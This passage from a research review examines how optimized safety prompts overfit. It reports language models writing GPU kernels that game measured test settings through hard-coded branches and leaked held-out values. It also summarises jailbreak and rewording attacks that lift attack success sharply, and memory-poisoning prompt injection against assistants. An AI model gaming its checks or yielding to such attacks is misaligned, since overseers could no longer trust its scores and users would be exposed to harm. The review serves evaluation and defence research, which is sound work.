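| REVOLVE | 41 | 131 | 42.0% | 43.9% |
| TextReg | 41 | 160 | 42.0% | 47.0% |

TextGrad's prompts became more than eight times as long and performed slightly worse than the seed. Length cannot fully explain this, because REVOLVE's prompts were shorter than TextReg's but less accurate. When Fu and colleagues added only a length penalty to TextGrad, its average over the four harder puzzle sets rose from 53.3% to 55.5%, while TextReg reached 60.2%.

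Part of TextReg's lead came from making more calls to GPT-4o, 174 per search against 84 for TextGrad. When TextGrad had a budget of 180 calls and used them to choose among eight rewrites at each step, its average rose to 57.9%, reducing TextReg's lead from about 7 points to 2.3. The remaining difference is a fairer estimate of how much controlling length and scope contributed.

TextReg's prompts did slightly worse than TextGrad's on fresh puzzles of the original, easier kind, scoring 91.5% against 92.2% on logic puzzles with three objects and 86.0% against 89.8% on shuffled objects. TextGrad also beat the seed prompt on both. A developer who tested only on fresh items from the original source would therefore have chosen TextGrad and missed its weakness on harder puzzles. Most of the overfitting here is in the shift gap, not the reuse gap. This comparison is imperfect because a different model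 solved the three-object puzzles.

None of these experiments measured refusals. The closest evidence from open-ended writing is a small test in which models had to write a sentence using given concepts. The seed prompt scored 87%, TextGrad's prompt 83% and TextReg's 88%.

### Gaps between validation and test scores

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much of a prompt's improvement carries over to fresh items on five benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote the prompts for two smaller models in at most three rounds. It received every success and failure on a feedback set and, from the second round, every validation item whose outcome had changed. The test items stayed out of the search. Some of the results were:

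| Task and model | Gain on validation | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 |
| Following exact instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 |
| Classifying hearsay evidence, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 |
| Classifying hearsay evidence, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 |
| Average of ten runs on MMLU exam questions | +2.9 | +2.6 |
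| Average of all 17 edited prompts | +7.9 | +5.2 |

About two thirds of the average gain carried over from validation to test. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, nine also improved on test, and the other three each did worse by one test item. The individual results are uncertain because most validation sets had 14 to 32 items.

Choosing the prompt with the highest validation score does not seem to explain the whole gap between validation and test gains. In eight of the 17 runs, the optimizer returned the last prompt regardless of its score. Those prompts gained an average of 7.8 points on validation and 3.4 on test, a larger gap than in the nine runs that returned the prompt with the highest validation score. The two groups used different mixes of tasks and models, so the comparison does not show that selection is harmless, but it is consistent with the idea that feedback from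 the validation items can produce a gap without selection.

The hearsay run with GPT-4.1 Mini shows how hard it can be to recognize overfitting from a prompt's text. Under American law, hearsay is roughly an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. The optimizer produced a six-step procedure that reads like a textbook and retells none of the test cases. With it, the model's score rose from 19 to 24 out of 25 on validation, but only from 35 to 36 out of 49 on test. The model corrected seven test answers but got six wrong that it had previously answered correctly. In a safety suite, six such errors would mean that the model now answers six harmful requests it refused under the seed prompt, and the total score would hide this.

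Mitra and Mahmud tried to prevent copying by telling GPT-5 not to reuse the scenario of any item it had received, even with different names. They then checked whether the prompts shared any eight-word sequence with the benchmark items. Of the 19 prompts they checked, two of which were unchanged seeds, 16 shared none. The other three shared a common mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-or-false options. The validation gap in these runs therefore arose without long verbatim copying, the most obvious sign of memorization. However, the check does not rule out paraphrases, and nothing enforced the instruction against them.

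### When the gap is large

The strongest evidence about the effect of showing test items to the optimizer comes from a separate test that Mitra and Mahmud ran with an earlier version of their method. When the 64 hearsay test items were kept out of the search, correct answers rose from 44 to 47. When the same items were used as feedback, correct answers rose to 61, which is 14 more, or 22 percentage points. This was a single run, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference this large.

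A safety suite used for both feedback and scoring creates the same conditions, although the seed prompt in the running example can gain at most 5 points on it. The possible inflation is much larger with a weaker seed prompt.

Whether the failures have a common cause also seems to matter. In the task about private details, most failures occur because a name, employer or similar detail remains in the text, and one systematic instruction can address all of them. Hearsay questions depend more on the facts of each case, so a procedure that resolves one set of borderline cases may not resolve the next. The ten failures in a safety suite could be of either kind. If the model complied in all ten because it overlooked impersonation, a general instruction would probably help with fresh requests too. If the failures were unrelated, the prompt would tend to gain a separate rule for each.

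The choice of optimizer affects overfitting even on the same task. On mathematics, Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA kept most of its gain on held-out problems, while SkillOpt kept almost none. Small validation sets add noise in every case.

### GPU programs that fit their test settings

The process is easier to see in a search over programs, because a program's rules are explicit. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) write GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, for 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. Nobody instructed the models to exploit the tests.

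In each round, a model revised the current program. The test software then ran the new version, usually on three settings such as particular problem sizes, checked its results and measured its speed. The model received detailed results for these settings. If the combined score improved, the new version replaced the old one. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program once on a setting that had not been used in the scoring. The task descriptions required programs that worked for any setting.

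The searches produced 53 programs that ran at least 5% faster than the seed on the measured settings. For 16 of them (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting, where ten ran slower than the seed, two gave wrong results, and four ran at about the seed's speed.

Gallego distinguishes four types of failure:

| Type | What the program does | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Runs fast on the measured settings and neglects the others | 8.1 times the seed's speed on measured settings, 0.9 times on the held-out one | 9 |
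| B | Contains an error in a part that the measured settings never use | 36.5 times the seed's speed, then wrong results | 2 |
| C | Has a special branch for the held-out setting, which the task description had revealed | 10.4 times the seed's speed on measured settings, 15.7 times on the held-out one | 4, all counted as successes |
| D | Uses a strategy that suits the statistics of the measured data | 6.9 times the seed's speed on evenly spread data, 1.02 times on skewed data | 3 |

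The other two of the 16 failures were benign. Those programs had real improvements, but the held-out setting already ran so close to the hardware limit that there was no room for a gain. That leaves 14 of 53 wins that overfitted, or 18 (34%) if the four type C programs that passed the held-out test are included.

In the type A example, the program checks whether a parameter equals 2, the value in every measured setting, and if so runs a specially optimized routine. The task description prohibited hard-coding such values. The program technically complied because it reads the value at run time and branches on it. Another type A program contained no new branch. A change to a shared routine doubled its speed in the measured mode, but the held-out mode used the routine five times as often and ran at a third of the seed's speed. Searching the code for suspicious conditions would have found only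 the first program.

### The redaction test

The type C programs appeared because the descriptions of three tasks had accidentally revealed the held-out setting. Gallego ran new searches on these tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once without the revealing details. Four programs from the searches with the original description had special branches that relied on those details, and no such branches appeared when the details were removed.

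The overall pass rate was similar with the disclosure (seven of nine) and without it (eight of nine). In several cases, a general program also did well on the held-out setting, so the special branch had been unnecessary. The exception was GPT-5.5 on a cryptographic task where the held-out setting required different arithmetic. On that setting, its program ran 2.31 times as fast as the seed with the disclosure but 0.68 times as fast without it, so the leak had hidden a real failure.

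One program still had a branch for the held-out setting after the redaction. GPT-5.5 had included a standard size from a well-known cryptographic scheme, which it could know without the description. The program optimized every size it listed and did well on the held-out one. Hiding a test setting therefore offers little protection if a model can guess it from public standards.

The study's percentages are uncertain. The main experiment included only one search per combination of model and task, all on one type of chip. Gallego repeated three of the searches with Opus 4.7. One gave nearly the same result, one again lost speed on the held-out setting but through a different specialization, and one did not reproduce its original win. A language model classified the failures, and a second model, which did not see the original labels, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. On the simpler question of whether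 a program had overfitted, they agreed on 18.

### From programs to prompts

Gallego also proves that a search can inflate its score even if the only feedback is which of two candidates did better. The argument applies to any candidates that can recognize groups of test items, which could be topics in a safety suite, and do better on some groups than on others. By chance, some topics will make up a larger share of the suite than of the source. A prompt that makes the model stricter on those topics and more lenient on the rest will score higher, although the true refusal rate has not changed.

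For a test set of 48 items in 12 equally likely groups, six comparisons are enough to raise the expected score by at least 3 points, and in simulation the increase is about 14 points. These figures assume that a candidate can succeed on every item in one group and fail on every item in another. If a prompt could change the refusal rate by only 5 points per topic, the simulated inflation would be about 1.4 points.

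The assumption fits programs better than prompts. A program can test whether a number equals 2 and run different code if it does. A system prompt can name a topic, but it can't fix exactly which requests the model will treat as part of that topic. A rule about the topic may also affect neighboring topics or fail on some requests it names. This imprecision makes it harder to fit single items exactly, and it may allow a narrow rule to help more widely than its wording suggests.

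The two searches also differ in what happens outside the tested cases. A neglected branch in a program can be very slow or wrong, whereas a model given a request outside the prompt's list still has its safety training and any remaining general instructions. A list of extra prohibitions will therefore more often leave other refusals unchanged than sharply reduce them. An edit that removes a general rule or adds an exception is more dangerous and comes closer to a type B failure.

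Using 200 requests instead of three settings protects against overfitting less than it seems to, because the seed prompt fails on only ten of the requests and the optimizer can focus on those. Prompts can also have Type D failures. If every request in the suite is a single direct question in English, an instruction that looks general may work mainly for such questions, and its wording may not show this.

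Type C also has a close counterpart. The harm categories of public safety collections are easy to find and may already be in a prompt-writing model's training data. A prompt that lists those categories could do equally well on the suite and on fresh requests from the same collection, leaving no reuse gap. Its weakness would appear only on harms outside those categories, as part of the shift gap.

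## Whether refusal survives rewording

Rewording is the mildest change that can cause a shift gap. The harmful aim stays the same, so a model that based refusals on that aim would refuse the new versions about as often as the old ones. Researchers have measured the effect of rewording mainly on trained models with ordinary instructions, not on optimizer-written prompts. Their results show how much refusal can depend on wording before any prompt optimization.

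### Learning to refuse on wording

A model can learn to associate refusal with words that often appear in harmful requests but aren't harmful themselves. Xue, Qi and colleagues studied this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026). They looked at safety fine-tuning, where a developer trains a model further on harmful requests paired with refusals. They had GPT-4o turn each harmful training request into a harmless one that kept most of the wording. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of it legally.

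They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which had refused only 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, but a model trained only to refuse may refuse almost anything. A second run is more informative because it gave 80% of the weight to helpful answers to ordinary requests. The model still refused 71% of the harmless versions, falling to 45% as GPT-4o moved their wording further from the originals. Part of this drop may be because the most distant versions also left out details. The experiment shows that familiar wording can be enough to cause a refusal, but not that the model would answer a harmful request without that wording.

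A prompt optimizer doesn't change the model's weights, but it can write the same dependence into the prompt, as it did with the list containing "forge" and "untraceable" in the invented safety clause. Suppose 180 of the suite's 200 requests contain an openly sinister word. A prompt that made the model refuse based on those words alone would score 90%, even if the model never recognized what a request was for. The 300 support tasks would hardly lower the prompt's score, because customers rarely use such words in support requests.

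### An audit of AdvBench and HarmBench

Public collections of harmful requests may have this weakness. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined HarmBench and AdvBench, an older collection of 520 requests. They removed common words and instructions such as "write", then drew word clouds of the 40 most frequent single words, pairs and triples. They marked as cues both expressions that sound harmful by themselves, such as "steal", and those that signal harm in context, such as "without getting caught".

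Golchin and Wetter conclude that both collections overuse such cues, since real attackers seldom state their aims so openly. That is plausible, but a word cloud shows only which expressions are common, not what share of requests contain one. Testing the claim about real attackers would require a sample of real attacks.

Their count of near-duplicates is more exact. They used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, and compared every pair of requests within a collection. They counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other request reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's requests were duplicates. At 0.85, about 89% were, compared with just over 6% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at 0.85 compared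 with 3.5% in its mathematics sample.

Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for calling two requests duplicates. The comparison may also be a little unfair, because requests that share an opening and a topic will look more alike than word problems that each tell a different story. But AdvBench still has many duplicates at the strictest thresholds, with over 11% at 0.99.

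For their later experiments, Golchin and Wetter merged duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.9, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests. If the same proportion held in the company's suite, its 200 requests would contain about 80 distinct ones. If duplicates always had the same outcome and came in groups of equal size, the standard error of a 95% refusal rate would be about 2.4 points instead of 1.5, so luck would have more influence on which candidate wins. A narrow rule would also raise the score more, since a rule about one group would fix two or three items. Duplicates can also undermine a held-out split if they fall on both sides of it.

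### Removing the cues

When Golchin and Wetter reworded the 207 AdvBench requests to remove the cues, the mean attack success rate across ten trained models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%.

If the new requests still asked for the same harm, most of the original refusals had depended on wording. But rewording can easily make a request milder. To guard against this, Golchin and Wetter had a judge model compare each answer with the aim of the original request, and they counted an attack as successful only if the answer was both unsafe and usable in practice. Answers to the original requests only had to be unsafe, so the stricter standard for reworded requests should have made the increase smaller.

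GPT-5.1 did both the rewording and the judging, which is a weakness. If it misunderstood a request's aim when rewording it, it could repeat the mistake when judging the answer. Golchin and Wetter also compared its ratings with human ones. Better support comes from a separate experiment in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), in which both models and people checked that the aim had stayed the same. One model answered 12 of 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly.

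Another problem with using a model as judge is that judges disagree. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested several models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 3.4% of the requests and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B to 5.7%. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the rates were 17.0% and 13.1%, which reverses the order of the two models.

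A judge that reacts to wording might explain some of the 84-point rise. One that is simply too strict or too lenient would not, since GPT-5.1 scored the answers to both versions, though with different instructions. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on equivalent wordings of a refusal. The average safety scores were between 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1, so large errors seem to be rare. Yet every rewording had at least one request for which its score differed from the original's by more than 0.94.

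Both Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, a company that supplies data to AI developers and could benefit if people thought the public collections were poor. This matters little for the duplicate count, which anyone can repeat with the same collections and embedding model, but more for the rewording result, because they chose the examples that guided the rewording and wrote the judge's instructions. Karne's result makes it credible that wording has a large effect, but it does not confirm the 87.54% figure.

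### Rewordings with smaller effects

Other kinds of rewording have much less effect. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five trained models 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, each in its original wording and in four new versions: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect version. The rate of harmful answers differed from that for the original wording by a statistically significant amount in only six of 20 comparisons, and in five of those it was lower.

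One likely reason for the difference is that translation usually keeps a request's openly harmful meaning, whereas Golchin and Wetter set out to remove the cues. The indirect versions are harder to reconcile with Karne's result. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they lowered the refusal rate from 71.4% to 61.6%, but also lowered the rate of harmful answers from 14.9% to 7.3%. According to the judge, only 82.4% of the indirect versions kept the original aim, compared with 92% to 94% of the others, so some had become harmless questions. Karne also counted a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts, while Zhou and colleagues used a single attempt.

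In a suite that records only refusals, the Gemini result would count as a loss of safety. Anyone who adds reworded requests to a suite therefore needs to check that each one keeps the aim of the original, and to judge the content of the model's answers.

### Scoring a paraphrase family

A paraphrase family is a set of differently worded requests with the same harmful aim. Suppose a family has ten wordings and the model refuses each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it refuses all ten is

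$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A model that refuses 95% of requests could still answer at least one wording in about 40% of families of reworded requests. This matters because a user whose first request is refused can reword it and try again.

Failures may not be independent across wordings. With an ordinary refusal rate of 95%, if the same 5% of aims succeed in every wording, the model refuses all ten wordings in 95% of families. If no family has more than one failure, the same refusal rate means that half of the families contain a failure, so the model refuses all ten wordings in only 50% of them.

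Three scores bring out these differences. Let *r<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if the model refuses wording *j* of aim *i*, and 0 otherwise, for *n* aims with *m* wordings each:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} r_{ij} \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_{ij} \qquad \text{all refused} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j r_{ij}$$

The mean score weights every request equally. The worst-case score is the refusal rate for the kind of wording the model refuses least often, so every family must include the same kinds of wording. The all-refused score is the share of families in which the model refuses every member. It is never higher than the worst-case score, which is never higher than the mean.

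Zhou and colleagues' results allow the same comparison for harmful answers, where lower is better. The averages in the third column follow from their rates for the five wordings:

| Model | Original wording | Average of five | Worst single wording | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
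| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

An average across wordings can hide harmful answers to some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was safer on average when requests were reworded, but it gave a harmful answer to at least one wording of 27.8% of the requests, nearly twice its rate on the original wording. Zhou and colleagues, who measured refusals instead of harmful answers, found that the models refused some wordings but not others for 15% to 39% of the requests.

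These extra failures do not seem to come from random variation between attempts. Zhou and colleagues repeated the original requests five times on two of the models, at the setting that minimizes randomness, and none of the 370 produced a new harmful answer. Their judge also agreed closely with a human annotator on 185 answers. Excluding rewordings that no longer kept the original request's aim hardly changed the results.

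The failures overlap a great deal. Depending on the model, 12% to 28% of requests produced a harmful answer in at least one wording, compared with the 26% to 58% expected if the failures had been independent. Three of the four rewordings used the same translation tool, which may explain part of the overlap. Because of this overlap, the calculation that gives 60% for ten wordings is probably too pessimistic for families like these.

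The all-refused score also depends on the size of the family. If each wording were refused independently 95% of the time, the score would be 77% for five wordings and 36% for twenty, so a developer can compare two prompts only on families of the same size. Larger families reveal more failures, but each added wording reveals fewer new ones. In Zhou and colleagues' data, testing one wording revealed on average 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five, and testing three revealed 85%.

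### Twenty versions of SORRY-Bench

SORRY-Bench comes with 20 modified versions of its requests: six changes in writing style, five forms of persuasion, four ciphers and five translations. Latif and colleagues ran all of them on trained models, including several newer ones than Zhou and colleagues had used. These are the rates of harmful answers according to SORRY-Bench's own judge:

| Model | Original | Mean of 20 versions | Worst version | Mean of writing styles |
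|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 13.4% | 26.1% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.7% | 57.6% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 21.0% | 58.5% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 32.8% | 91.5% | 24.1% |

For Claude Opus 4.8, the mean of the 20 versions is slightly below the original rate, although one version more than doubled it. The ciphers lower the mean because the model gave harmful answers to them only 0.8% of the time. Latif and colleagues point out that a low rate on a cipher may just mean that the model failed to decode the request. Without the four ciphers, the mean would be 26.0%, somewhat above the original rate.

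For every model in the table except GPT-5.5, the worst version was a form of persuasion, which is closer to an attack style than to plain rewording. The changes in writing style are a better test of rewording, and on average they added only 0.4 to 2.3 points for the three large models. They added 11 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had the lowest rate of the four on the original requests, so a low rate on one wording does not guarantee a low rate on others.

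The highest of 20 noisy rates is also partly luck, like the top score among many candidates. With 440 requests, luck might add a few points, which matters for GPT-5.5's 9-point increase but hardly for increases of 35 or more.

### A stability measure for harmless requests

An unstable model can also refuse one wording of a harmless request and accept another. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) studies this with ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 harmless prompts that look somewhat risky, made from 2,000 originals with five paraphrases each. ParaGuard therefore measures inconsistent refusal of harmless requests, not missed refusals of harmful ones.

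For each prompt that a model refuses, the method finds the five most similar prompts that the model accepts. It scores how differently the model processes the refused prompt and each accepted one, using three signals: the representations of the words, the probabilities the model assigns to them, and how predictable each prompt is as a whole. The average over the five pairs is the refused prompt's Confusion Index. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the spread of the index across refused prompts.

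Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but their Confusion Rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues take this as evidence that Mistral's refusals contradict its other decisions more often. However, two identical prompts would score zero, and the score rises as the prompts in a pair become less alike, so a high rate may partly mean that the model accepted nothing very similar to what it refused. The nearest accepted prompt may also come from a different family. For a safety suite, the share of families with mixed outcomes is simpler to interpret, and it works for both harmful and harmless requests.

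### One published scenario in 200 wordings

The wording in a public suite may also be unusual in a way that makes a model look less safe than it is. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, by the research foundation Aithos, reports a test of one insider-trading scenario that other researchers published in November 2023. Aithos wrote 200 equivalent versions, with 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. It ran each version 100 times on several trained models and counted how often the model carried out the illegal trade.

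On the published wording, Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs and Llama 3.3 in over 85%. Qwen 3 made it about as often on versions of similar length, but rarely on the much longer versions and almost never on the much shorter ones. Llama 3.3 was reliable only on the much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade on any version.

Aithos suggests that the published text had entered the training data of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 and created a narrow blind spot. The evidence is weak. Qwen 3 failed about as often on versions of similar length, which the training data could not have contained word for word. Several older models, including Claude Haiku 3, also did worst near the published wording, though some had training data that predated its publication. For these models, Aithos suggests that the published text happens to have a length and structure that draw out the violation,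 which could also explain the newer models' results.

The roughly 20,000 runs per model make the individual rates fairly precise, but all the runs use a single scenario. They support the conclusion that results from one wording can be badly misleading about a model's behaviour on the others, but they don't show that exposure in training was the cause. To show that, researchers would need many scenarios and, ideally, two copies of a model that differed only in whether their training data included the published text.

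### From trained models to optimized prompts

All of these studies measured trained models, so a developer cannot use their figures to estimate the effect of a prompt search. To measure that effect, the developer again needs to compare the optimized prompt with the seed prompt, this time on the same paraphrase families.

Suppose the company writes nine rewordings of each request in its suite. In an invented case, the seed prompt fails on ten aims in every wording and succeeds on the other 190 in every wording. The optimizer adds rules that fix the suite's wording of those ten aims and three of the nine rewordings:

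| | Suite wording | Mean of ten wordings | All ten refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Optimized prompt | 100% | 97% | 95% |

The suite score has risen by 5 points and the mean by 2. The all-refused score has not changed, even though the model now refuses 30 rewordings that it used to answer, because a persistent user can still get help with the same ten aims. The mean is better for measuring partial progress, and the all-refused score is better for judging protection against someone who keeps rephrasing.

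Optimization on a few items can also improve refusal of other requests, including reworded ones. Latif and colleagues tuned the weights of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 30 prompts, half of them harmful. Their method tries random weight changes and moves towards those that score better, much like a prompt search that receives scores but no comments. The rate of harmful answers fell from 38.5% to 19.0% on the original SORRY-Bench requests and from 58.8% to 23.4% on the worst of the 20 versions. This was a single training run, and the settings may have differed between the before and after measurements. A prompt optimizer can also name particular requests in the prompt, which random weight changes cannot do as directly.

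If the test suite includes harmless requests that contain sinister words, the optimizer is less likely to choose a prompt that relies on word lists. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that look risky. Zhou and colleagues reworded these prompts too. The models answered the original wording but refused at least one new wording for 6% to 18% of the prompts, depending on the model.

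## Optimized safety prompts against unseen attack styles

An attack style changes how a harmful request reaches the model, for instance by hiding it in a document or setting it inside a story, whereas rewording leaves the request in plain view. To check whether a search has fitted the prompt to particular attack styles, a developer can run the search against some styles and then test both the seed prompt and the optimized prompt on a style the search didn't use.

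### A GEPA prompt for assistants with memory

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Hidden in Memory*. They used GEPA to protect assistants that save notes about a user and reuse them in later conversations. In the attacks, the user uploads a document containing inserted text meant to make the assistant save a false note. The assistant should answer the user's question and save nothing, so they counted unwanted notes instead of missing refusals.

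The seed was a short handwritten suffix to the system prompt. It told the model to distrust instructions in documents and to save nothing because of them unless the user confirmed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed new versions, which GEPA tested on GPT-5.4-nano and Kimi-K2.5. A candidate earned a point whenever the model ignored an attack or carried out a genuine request to save something. To discourage narrow prompts, Pulipaka and colleagues reduced the scores of long suffixes by up to 15% and told Claude to write general rules and not to copy text from the attacks.

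In the first stage of the search, which used a fairly weak attack, the seed prompt produced the right behaviour in 11 of 24 validation trials and the best candidate in about 22. Pulipaka and colleagues used a stronger attack in the second stage, and the same candidate succeeded in only 6 of 24 trials. The new validation set contained a larger share of attacks, but this cannot explain most of the drop, because a candidate with 22 successes must have stopped at least 14 of the 16 attacks in the first set, while one with six can have stopped at most 6 of the 20 in the second.

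The second stage continued from this candidate, explored 13 candidates and found one that succeeded in all 24 trials. For the final test, Pulipaka and colleagues used a third attack, which they had developed with access to the format of the defended prompt. They ran it on 100 held-out samples and added 60 genuine requests to save something:

| Model | Attacks that wrote to memory, seed suffix | Attacks that wrote to memory, GEPA suffix | Genuine requests saved, both suffixes |
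|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 1% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 94% | 38% | 100% |

The optimized suffix clearly beat the seed on an attack that the search had not used, and it did not block genuine requests. Those requests were easy, though, because the user directly asked the assistant to remember something and attached no document. A request to save a detail from an uploaded document would be a harder test.

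### Why the suffix worked better on GPT-5.4

The search used Kimi-K2.5 but not GPT-5.4, although it did use the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. If the suffix had mainly fitted the models used in the search, Kimi should have had the better result. The problem seems to be how Kimi responds to this suffix when the attack changes.

Kimi resisted all ten attacks in the last validation set, but it resisted the new attack only 62% of the time. If its true rate on the search attack had also been 62%, it would have had about a 0.8% chance of resisting all ten, and the chance that at least one of 13 such candidates would do so would have been roughly 10%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the validation set was too small to rule it out.

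Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that the suffix's style is less compatible with how Kimi follows instructions. The suffix may also be partly fitted to the search attack. Its main rule is general and allows saving something only if the user's own typed message asks for it. But another part describes how inserted instructions are commonly phrased, despite the precautions against narrow rules. GPT-5.4 might have applied the general rule, while Kimi relied more on the description, which may fit the new attack less well. Repeating the test without the description would help show whether this happened.

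A larger test on 500 samples compared the attack from the second stage of the search with the new attack. It included newer models and counted only notes that matched the attacker's aim:

| Model | Search attack, seed | Search attack, GEPA | New attack, seed | New attack, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 1.2% | 90.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89.4% | 0.4% | 96.6% | 25.2% |
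| Kimi-K2.6 | 86.6% | 6.2% | 98.8% | 64.6% |

The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for DeepSeek, which makes little difference here. With the GEPA suffix, neither attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both had already failed on Gemini with the seed.

Compared with the seed, the GEPA suffix reduced successful attacks on Kimi-K2.6 by 80 points for the search attack and by 34 for the new one, a difference of 46 points. On GPT-5.4, the reduction was only 6 points larger for the search attack. A company that optimized a prompt on one model and then used it with another could therefore get anything from nearly full protection to very little.

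Testing against the search attack alone could also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a handwritten combination of the seed suffix and markers around the untrusted document. On GPT-5.5, it let through 1.8% of search attacks, slightly more than the GEPA suffix, but only 2.6% of new attacks, against 15.2% for GEPA. On Kimi-K2.6, it let through 3.0% of new attacks. But on DeepSeek it let through 56.4% of new attacks, much worse than the GEPA suffix, so this handwritten defence did not transfer reliably between models either.

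### Earlier attempts to avoid fitting fixed attacks

Three methods from 2024 addressed this problem by learning a fixed addition to the prompt. *Prompt Adversarial Tuning* trained a prefix adversarially against attacks, and also used harmless requests in training to preserve useful answers. *Robust Prompt Optimization* alternated between improving an attack and improving a defensive suffix, so each new suffix had to counter an attack developed against the previous one rather than attacks from a predefined list.

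*Directed Representation Optimization* estimated a direction associated with refusal in the model's internal representations of requests. It then learned a safety prompt that moved harmful requests along this direction and harmless ones the opposite way. The prompt consisted of numerical vectors called embeddings, not words. Such a prompt depends less on the wording of particular attacks, but it still depends on the requests used to estimate the direction.

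*Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with its own, which creates a new defensive embedding for every request. A small neural network takes the representation of the request from an intermediate layer of the model, turns it into this embedding, and inserts the embedding before the next layer. Training changes only the small network, which learns to make the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones helpfully.

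They trained the network on 50 examples of two attack types, one generated by computer search and one written by people. They then tested it on nine types, including plain harmful requests, with 230 unseen prompts each. These are the average attack success rates on five models from 2023 and 2024:

| Defence | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | OpenChat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
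| None | 6.8% | 59.5% | 35.4% | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| Prompt Adversarial Tuning | 5.7% | 62.1% | 21.3% | 8.7% | 69.3% |
| Robust Prompt Optimization | 2.6% | 58.0% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 71.4% |
| Directed Representation Optimization | 1.6% | 40.0% | 16.2% | 6.1% | 62.9% |
| One fixed embedding | 12.3% | 22.9% | 47.2% | 9.5% | 79.3% |
| A new embedding for each request | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The older methods helped on some models and did almost nothing on others. *Robust Prompt Optimization* had the best result among them, on Vicuna, but with it Vicuna answered only 11.8% of harmless requests that looked risky, down from 90.9% without a defence. These figures all come from developers of a competing method, who may not have tuned the older ones equally well.

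### Transfer from two attack types to seven others

The averages in the table combine the two attack types used in training with the seven others. On those seven, Obidov and colleagues' method let through 0.4% to 1.6% of attacks, depending on the model, compared with 0.4% to 1.3% on new examples of the two training types. There was therefore almost no shift gap. The method also let through 93% to 98% of harmless requests that looked risky.

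This is the strongest transfer result in these experiments, but some of the "unseen" attacks are more novel than others. Most of the seven other attack types also use computer searches to find text that weakens refusals, and one is a direct variant of a type used in training. The attack in which another language model writes the requests is a tougher test. On Vicuna and OpenChat, it succeeded more often than any other type, at 3.5% and 4.4%, but most of the protection still carried over, since it had succeeded 73% and 97% of the time without a defence.

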